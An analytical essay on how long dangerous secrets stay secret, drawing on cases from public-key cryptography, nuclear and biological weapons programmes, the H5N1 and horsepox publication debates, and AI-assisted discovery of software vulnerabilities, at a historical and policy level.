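For a few larger secrets, historians can measure the lead time directly. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea now called public-key cryptography. Ellis could show that it was possible but had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, solved the problem in an evening. Malcolm Williamson found a different method the following year.

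GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States, together with essentially the same method as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is very close to Cocks's method. GCHQ's lead had lasted about six years for the general idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. The agency acknowledged its work only in December 1997. The story also shows how much λ can vary between searchers, since Cocks solved in an evening a problem that had been open inside the agency for three years.

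Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. The technique attacks a cipher by studying how differences between messages carry through to their encrypted forms. Researchers at IBM knew of it by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By most accounts the NSA already knew of it. After discussions with the agency, IBM designed the cipher to resist the technique and did not explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed that IBM had known of it.

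That secret lasted at least sixteen years, even though the cipher was public and cryptographers all over the world were studying it. The academic field was small in the 1970s, which must have helped to protect it. But the same field took only a few years to reinvent public-key cryptography, so its size can't be the whole explanation. The secret that lasted longer may have been harder to discover, or fewer people may have thought to look for it.

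The principle behind large hydrogen bombs spread among states with very different resources. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked it out at the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Soviet physicists arrived at the same principle in 1954 and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. These four tests came about three, five, fifteen and sixteen years after the first American one.

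The long gaps partly reflect late starts. China did not test its first atomic bomb until October 1964, but it tested a full hydrogen bomb only 32 months later. France took eight and a half years to make the same step, although it was richer and had started earlier.

These discoveries also may not have been fully independent. Historians still argue over what Soviet physicists learned from spies or from the fallout of American tests, and by French accounts a British official confirmed in 1967 that one of France's ideas was right. Even without such help, every later state knew that somebody had succeeded. Such knowledge also helps people find software flaws. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced developer can sometimes find a flaw from just a hint that a particular piece of code contains one, so many researchers avoid discussing their work even hypothetically.

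Cases like these exclude secrets that have never come out, so their average lead time is probably shorter than the true average. The RAND study largely avoids this problem because Ablon and Bogart started with a set of secrets and then checked which had come out.

### Bug-hunting with AI

Both software studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws. These models increase *n*, because anyone can run them, and λ, because they work fast. They may also make people's discoveries overlap more, because so many people use the same few models.

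In 2026, software maintainers began to report that different people were independently finding the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. By April it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, different people were reporting the same bug, which Tarreau says had never happened before.

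Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, described the same pattern that month. Independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period in which the finder and the maintainers keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix. In May, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimated that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receives "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. The invalid reports, by contrast, all seem to be wrong in different ways.

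The kernel's developers have changed their rules in response. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public, in an exchange recorded in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026). The kernel's guide for reporters, *security bugs*, now tells people who used AI to treat the bugs they find as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". It still asks them not to publish code that triggers the bug. Torvalds blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives the same explanation for duplicates at curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

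Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, concludes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidentiality matters much less than it did, because an attacker can ask a model to find vulnerabilities instead of waiting for them to be announced. Valsorda adds that attackers probably share defenders' bottleneck of working out which of a model's many findings are real.

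This is good evidence that collisions have become more common in popular open-source software, but weaker evidence of how much more common. Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression of one project, with no earlier figure for comparison. The number of duplicates would also rise because more people are searching, even if each person were no more likely than before to find a particular flaw.

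Controlled comparisons at first seem to contradict the maintainers. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

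Even with overlap this low, searchers may still often find the same flaws, because Echo compared three models and a popular project has far more searchers. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, two searches will rarely both find it. But the chance that at least one of a hundred independent searches finds it is over 99%.

Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that AI coding agents find with a reference list of bugs found by people. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a listed bug that none of nine runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found. If all bugs of the same type were equally easy to find, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% no matter how many of the nine runs had found the bug. The holder of a particular secret can therefore learn very little from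 an average rate of rediscovery. Many people with the same model may find an obvious flaw within hours, while all of them miss another flaw in the same program.

Switching models helps a little in finding hidden flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests ten models on 95 real flaws that AI had discovered earlier. The best model found 65 in four passes, and one pass from each of the four leading models would find about 68. All ten models together found 84. Twelve passes shared among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, so money was not much of an obstacle.

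People and models seem to miss different flaws. In *PROBE*, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as they agreed with the human list, across 28 types of bug. A flaw that a person found by an unusual route may therefore stay secret despite a great deal of AI searching, while one that a widely available model found is much less likely to. The RAND figures may also be a poor guide to how long AI-found flaws will stay secret, because they come from flaws that people found.

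Flaws found by the most capable models may stay secret longer, because fewer people can run an equally good search. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) examines six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Given three attempts at each, GPT-5.5 found three of the six for a total of about $61, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one. Both models searched files already known to contain a flaw, so an attacker who didn't know where to look would have a harder job. However, rival developers can search with their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had independently found the same weaknesses that they announced in December 2026.

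## How secrets leak through spies, publications and public clues

Fully independent rediscovery is rare, because a rival usually learns something from whoever made the discovery first. The rival may see the weapon used, read what its makers publish, notice what they have stopped publishing, or recruit somebody who works on it. Even a small clue can speed up the rival's own research, which a good enough spy can make unnecessary.

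Bostrom calls the danger in such cases an information hazard, which he defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Besides the hazards of specific data and general ideas, he describes an attention hazard. An adversary has many ways of doing harm and has to work out which are worth pursuing. Pointing out an especially effective one shortens that search, even if every fact about it is already public.

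### What a successful use gives away

On August 6, 1945, ten German scientists interned at Farm Hall, an English country house, heard on the radio that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Hidden microphones recorded their conversations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and that evening he guessed that a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that explained the physics of the bomb fairly well and estimated the uranium needed in kilograms. He had not been shown a design, but a few hints from the newspapers and the knowledge that somebody had succeeded were enough to make him do the calculation properly.

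On August 12 the US Army released an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what his staff could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Smyth left out how the plutonium bomb worked and much of the chemistry and metallurgy, but he reported that two ways of enriching uranium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, had worked on an industrial scale, and that graphite reactors had produced plutonium. A country starting from nothing now knew that these expensive plants could work.

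A Russian translation of the Smyth Report appeared in early 1946, in an edition of about 30,000 copies. The Soviet leadership already had more detailed information from spies, but it let only a few scientists see that information, while any engineer could read the report.

Knowing what worked for the first holder can also lead followers to copy its inefficient methods. The Americans tried gas centrifuges for enriching uranium but dropped them. Centrifuges later turned out to be far cheaper than either method the wartime project used on a large scale.

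### What silence gives away

From 1940, physicists in the United States withheld their fission papers from journals, largely because Szilard and a few others had pressed them to. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

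Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the legend suggests. Soviet intelligence had been receiving documents from the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's officials had better evidence than the absence of fission papers from journals. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he did not need a spy to make it. To prevent it, the editors would have had to keep publishing plausible but unimportant fission papers under the same famous names.

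A smaller deletion seems to have had a similar effect. In the first printing of his report, Smyth mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the reactors that made plutonium. The sentence was missing from the Princeton University Press edition published soon afterwards. The Russian translation included it, which suggests that someone in Moscow had compared the two versions and seen which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

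Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way. He considers *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir, rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Still, Flerov learned only that there was a secret, not what it was, and the wartime silence kept many useful measurements from both German and Soviet physicists.

### What one spy was worth

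Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and communist who had fled Nazi Germany, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a close copy of that design.

Anyone who receives stolen documents has to wonder whether the other side planted them, a problem that published documents mostly avoid. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, suspected this. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, made Fuchs's reports more credible by supplying his own account of the same bomb, though neither Hall nor Fuchs knew that the other was a spy.

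In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, writing after some Soviet sources had become available, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. On Holloway's estimate, Fuchs and the other spies cut the American lead from six or seven years to four.

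It is harder to say how much of this came from the bomb design itself. A stolen design saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last thing ready. The Soviet Union was so short of uranium after the war that its first plutonium-producing reactor did not start until June 1948, and producing enough plutonium for one bomb took about another year. If Soviet physicists could have finished their own design by then, Fuchs's description of the bomb saved them no time, although his reports on producing the material could still have helped. They did not test their own design, which was lighter and almost twice as powerful as the American one, until September 1951. They might have tested it sooner if they had not been busy copying the American bomb. The stolen design alone therefore probably saved two years at most.

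### Assembling the public pieces

By the 1960s, a state that wanted a bomb could find a great deal of relevant information in libraries. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American weapons design laboratories, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967 to learn how far that information would take such a state. "Nth country" was the analysts' term for whichever state might get the bomb next.

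According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use anything in the open literature and ask for computer calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. A committee of laboratory staff followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

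The three chose to design a plutonium bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, although they thought they could have finished a simpler uranium bomb much sooner. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 experts "tested" the design on paper. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Dobson said that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told the pair that the bomb would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

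Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the evidence doesn't support the common claim that the experiment proved nothing about designing a nuclear weapon is secret any more. In the surviving fragments of their critique, two Livermore reviewers write that their own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' predictions, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The reviewers used computer codes the physicists never had. Wellerstein suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most, but calls this a hunch.

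The records released since then weaken this objection but don't remove it. Frank called the experiment a success when he introduced the classified briefings on it, and a State Department official wrote in 1967 that the three had achieved a workable design. This is better evidence than one remark Dobson recalled decades later. But Frank had a stake in the project, the official was announcing a briefing rather than assessing the design, and the government still withholds the technical evaluation.

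The experimenters also had advantages that many countries would lack. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they listed "possible security leaks" they had come across at the laboratory and in the literature.

They also did not have to build anything. The laboratory estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. A country that produced a design without stealing one would still have to pay for the plants and their operation, and then turn the design into a working weapon, which takes skills that can't be learned from reading in a library.

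When the Department of Energy released the records, its reviewers blacked out the list of public sources that the physicists had used, all of them unclassified. Three able people had spent years finding out which publications mattered, and the list would have spared the next reader that work. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. A similar worry now applies to AI models, which can sometimes piece together facts that a developer has removed from their training data.

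In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In March the government persuaded a federal judge to forbid publication.

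The lawsuit helped to spread the secret. To win, the government had to argue that the article was dangerous, which confirmed that Morland was broadly right. Other people went looking for the same information, and one researcher found a highly sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had ended up because of a declassification error. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same material from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November.

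According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the magazine's staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought it more important to break a secrecy that left nuclear policy to a small elite. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The Nth Country physicists would have expected this, because they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. By 1979, a state with the means to use the idea Morland revealed could probably have found it without him.

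### One discloser is enough

The staff of *The Progressive* were trying to do good, and so was Hall, who feared what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly. Bostrom and colleagues show why good intentions offer little protection when many people hold the same secret. They named this problem the unilateralist's curse, and Sandberg applied the idea to human cloning.

Suppose that *N* people can each take some step, such as publishing a discovery, and that each will do so only if it seems good for the world. The true value of publishing is *V*, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error. If *V* is negative, publishing is a mistake, but anyone whose error is large and positive enough will think it a good idea. Call the chance of that *p* for each person. The chance that at least one person publishes then has the same form as the chance that one of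 many holders uses a weapon:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 100, the chance of publication is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the secret would probably come out even though each person has a 99% chance of judging correctly. When judgement is less reliable, a much smaller group is enough. If *V* is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four people the chance of publication is about half.

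The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Unlike in the case of the weapon, this doesn't require anyone to be hostile, reckless or biased in their judgement.

By the same formula, need-to-know rules that cut *N* from a hundred people to ten would lower the chance of disclosure at *p* = 1% from 63% to just under 10%. Training and advice that reduced *p*, making each of the hundred people ten times less likely to err, would have almost the same effect. But a hundred scientists with the same training may nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong, like searchers who share a blind spot.

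Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is to reason like a careful bidder at an auction, who knows that the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Someone about to publish what everyone else has kept quiet has probably overestimated the benefit too. In their example, true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, they can do so on any estimated value above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Other ways are to hold a vote or to follow an existing law or custom. Discussing the decision is the obvious remedy, but it may not be possible when the information itself is dangerous.

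They admit that some historical cases challenge their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as examples, and argues that deference already prevents far too many useful acts. It holds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.

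That last claim fits Los Alamos poorly. Fuchs and Hall both acted from conviction, and between them they gave away the design of the plutonium bomb. It is less clear that they erred in the model's sense, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, and a committed communist and an American general did not. When people disagree about what would be good, more careful estimates will not make them agree, and a government has to rely on vetting and punishment instead.

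In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might make a bomb possible. He decided to tell nobody, then changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British project. In most histories, that role belongs to the calculation Frisch and Peierls made a few months later, so Rotblat's silence would have gained very little time. When several people are close to the same discovery, one person's silence keeps it secret only until someone else reveals it.

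### The influenza papers

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish dangerous findings more often than physicists have, because most such findings in biology come from open, medically useful research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

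The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should publish them only without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In January, 39 influenza researchers, including the papers' main authors, agreed to pause such experiments for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year.

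In March 2012 the board reversed itself. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought that neither paper would let anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing which mutations to look for might improve outbreak monitoring, and that other countries might stop sharing data if the United States kept results to itself.

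The minority interpreted the same manuscript differently. To them, Fouchier's altered virus appeared both transmissible and as dangerous as the natural strain. They doubted that the list of mutations would help soon, since existing monitoring could not detect such a virus before it spread, and a virus in nature might evolve through different mutations. The country's chosen experts thus split twelve to six mainly over a question of fact, rather than over how to weigh science against security. A scientist deciding alone is unlikely to judge such a question more reliably.

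A practical problem also pushed the board towards publication. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks were supposed to receive the redacted details privately. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, who said that there was no good international mechanism for sharing them and that no agency would take on the job. Without such a mechanism, redaction would have kept the details from the people they were meant to help. The idea would still have been in circulation, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011.

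The US National Institutes of Health accepted the board's advice in April. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. Both papers were out by the end of June. The authors waited and an advisory body voted, so this was not a case of the unilateralist's curse. But the collective decision came after the experiments, when the only thing left to control was a text many people had already seen.

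American policy has since tried to move the decision earlier. Epstein explains that from 2013 the health department required a special review before funding work likely to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. One condition was that the virus could also arise naturally, so that researchers would not create a threat that would otherwise never exist. Epstein criticises the broader policy of 2024 for dropping that condition. None of these rules covers privately funded research.

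### The horsepox paper

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) describes how David Evans's team at the University of Alberta in Canada made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA in 2016, with money from the American drug company Tonix. Horsepox does not infect people, and the stated aim was a safer smallpox vaccine. But horsepox is closely related to the smallpox virus, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Two leading journals turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

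Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the paper describing the synthesis of horsepox should not have been published, because it reduced the uncertainty facing anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, and developing a vaccine did not require publishing the method. The synthesis itself may not have been needed either, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has said it would have shared its own horsepox sample. Inglesby also rejects the argument that the work was useful because it showed such a synthesis was possible, since the same argument would justify creating almost any new danger.

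Noyce and Evans (2018) defend their paper in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They write that skilled scientists did not need it, since earlier publications covered the same material, and that unskilled people could not use it, because the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and uncommon facilities. Making the virus themselves also left them free to develop it commercially. They had a lawyer review the relevant legislation, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agrees that publication did not greatly change the likelihood of smallpox returning.

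The paper could be dangerous only if some people fall between the two groups that Noyce and Evans describe, with the training to attempt the project but unsure whether it would succeed or how to get past a particular obstacle. Inglesby quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who found things in the paper that he would not have known how to do. If an expert like Endy learned something, such people probably exist, although nobody knows how many of them would want to cause an epidemic.

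Bans on technology have a mixed record, although Noyce and Evans also claim that all attempts to oppose technological advances over the centuries have failed. Their suggestion to control the products instead of the knowledge is more useful. In Canada, for example, possessing the smallpox virus is a crime no matter what anyone publishes.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The journals fit the pattern well because, as Inglesby observes, one willing journal can publish a paper that several others have rejected. If each journal has a one-in-three chance of accepting a paper that ought to stay unpublished, three submissions will get it into print about 70% of the time. It is less clear that Evans's team acted alone. By Inglesby's account, Evans sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, yet did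 not seek its approval and informed it only after the work was complete. Noyce and Evans say they had told the organisation about their research interests. The curse also requires that publication was a mistake, which it may not have been if Thiel is right about the risk.

The critics also risked creating an attention hazard. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that the press coverage spelled out what the paper implied for smallpox, so the dangerous part reached far more people than would ever read a virology paper. Public objections added to that coverage. An objection made to a funder or review committee before the experiment would have reached the people who could stop it and hardly anyone else.

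### Warning about something nobody can build

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and they might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

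The warning about mirror life is an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, because a malicious reader could learn from it that an obscure line of research might lead to a catastrophe. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, as saying that she could list the steps still needed to build one.

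Even so, the case for publishing was much stronger than it had been for horsepox. Two members of the group, writing in Think Global Health, put the technology ten to thirty years away, so a reader with bad intentions in 2024 could do nothing with the idea. The scientists moving towards it had harmless aims and would have continued if nobody had told them of the danger. They also needed to hear the reasons, as the physicists do in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, although the physicists Szilard had to warn could have built the bomb at once.

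The warning could still turn out badly. If the technology becomes cheap sooner than expected, the group will have told the world what to build with it, and nobody can withdraw a paper that millions have read about. But if the group had stayed silent, a laboratory might have completed the work before anyone there asked whether the result could be contained.

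## Skills that cannot be learned from documents

Noyce and Evans defended their horsepox paper partly by arguing that unskilled readers could not use it. If dangerous work is generally like that, a secret can be fully disclosed without spreading the capability. The argument against relying on ignorance assumes that anyone who gets the information also gets the capability. The most serious objection to that argument is that documents often leave out something a newcomer needs.

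Documents leave out tacit knowledge. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, describe it as knowledge that nobody has put into explicit form, and perhaps nobody can. The difference between the two matters because someone could still write down knowledge that has merely gone unrecorded.

### The laser builders

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, which looked cheap and simple enough for others to copy. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories tried to copy it. None got a laser working from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had talked to somebody from a laboratory with a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some groups failed even after long contact with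 people who had.

Collins later described one cause in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laser saw the capacitor raised on a metal frame, close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

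Yet the missing knowledge fits in one sentence. Nobody had written it down because people didn't understand that the length mattered. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) calls this weak tacit knowledge, meaning expert judgement that somebody could make explicit but usually hasn't. A restraint that depends on it can end when someone publishes a single footnote. The paper distinguishes weak tacit knowledge from somatic tacit knowledge, which is in a person's trained hands and eyes, and from communal tacit knowledge, which a team holds together.

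Such a restraint can still last a long time. Around 1980, Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, a property that matters for detecting gravitational waves. Western groups did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), which attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. Nobody was hiding the sapphire results, yet the delay was longer than the roughly sixteen years for which IBM and the NSA deliberately kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves.

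In both of Collins's cases, people who wanted the knowledge eventually got it, with help from those who already had it. A powerful actor that can't visit a rival's weapons laboratory can still recruit someone who works there. Fuchs was valuable to Moscow partly because, as a working physicist, he could answer questions about what he had sent.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) drew a hopeful conclusion from research like Collins's. If designing a bomb depends on skills that people pass on in person, those skills will be lost once designers stop practising and training successors. The physics and the documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention, though they did not claim that it would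 be complete or irreversible.

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the first bomb. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who described learning their trade over years of working beside experienced colleagues. Computer programs could predict only roughly how a design would behave, and designers had to judge when to believe them.

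They also looked at the countries that built the bomb later. The Manhattan Project took about three years. If a design were all a country needed, the later ones should have been much faster, since they knew that a bomb was possible and some had a description of one. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, even with Fuchs's reports. Britain took almost six from its decision in January 1947, although several of its leading designers had worked at Los Alamos.

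The British case fits their argument poorly. Britain had people with first-hand experience of building a bomb, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union to build its own. Money, factories and raw materials explain this better than skill does, and a shortage of uranium also delayed the Soviet bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a new nuclear state needs, including processing plants and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A country that lacks any of these will be slow, however good its designers are.

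The skill required also depends on the weapon. South Africa built six bombs of the simpler uranium type in the 1970s and 1980s without testing one in a nuclear explosion. Nobody can be certain they would have worked, but the United States was confident enough in that type to drop one on Hiroshima untested. The Nth Country physicists produced a credible design for the harder type without experience, though they never had to build it. Uninvention is therefore more plausible for a compact missile warhead than for a crude bomb in a truck.

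At least one weapons laboratory has forgotten how to make something. The United States made a classified material called Fogbank for one of its warheads until the late 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the country needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was faulty. According to a later account from Los Alamos, the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which its makers had not known about and which modern purification removed. Production resumed about a year late, at an extra cost of nearly $70 million.

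So the knowledge had been lost, and even the people who once had it could not have written it all down. But a country with money, old samples and a reason to hurry recovered it within a few years. Uninvention would delay a powerful actor by roughly that long, and the delay might be worth having if other countries used it to respond. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, institutions and beliefs.

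Nuclear states intend to keep their weapon-design skills. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories have used simulations and smaller experiments to keep their designers in practice. It is still unknown whether designers who have never seen a test could produce a reliable new warhead.

### Three biological weapons programmes

Nuclear programmes need scarce materials, so it is hard to tell how much skill matters. Biological weapons should be a better test, because much of the material and equipment is ordinary.

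The cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with graduate training in science. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed some of those members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From 1990 the cult repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have died from them. Its chemists did make the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than twenty people in two attacks, in 1994 and 1995, but the plant they had built to make it in large quantities never worked properly.

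Lack of skill is part of the explanation. The head of the biological work had trained with viruses but was working with bacteria, and the leaders gave important jobs to loyal members instead of the most capable ones. But the anthrax the cult released was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, so better technique alone would not have made it deadly. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless turns are little reason to expect another.

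States have had the same trouble on a larger scale. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that how a programme organises its people matters more than its access to materials and documents. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet when it set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan, written instructions from an existing plant were not enough. Managers also had to send experienced staff, and the work still took years. Secrecy made this worse, because rules meant to keep information from foreigners also kept Soviet scientists from learning from one another.

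Iraq restarted its biological weapons programme in 1985 and had filled bombs and missile warheads by 1990. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the results crude, and blames a shortage of experienced people and an authoritarian management style that discouraged them from sharing what they knew.

Poor organisation made Soviet biological weapons slower and more expensive to develop, but it did not prevent them. The programme could produce deadly anthrax by 1979, when an accidental release from a military plant killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

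These cases are also an unusual sample. Aum is well documented because it attacked people and its members stood trial. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme came from defectors and from the country's collapse, and inspectors could examine Iraq's only because Iraq lost a war. The record would omit a programme that succeeded quietly, which makes the skill barrier look higher than it is, and a group that gave up after a month, which makes it look lower. Defectors also had an interest in making a programme sound formidable, and Iraqi officials had an interest in making theirs sound feeble. War ended Iraq's work after about five years, so nobody knows what the programme would have produced in ten.

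Each failure has several possible causes, and historians cannot rerun the programme with a better teacher to see which mattered. An experiment with volunteers and harmless materials can approximate such a rerun.

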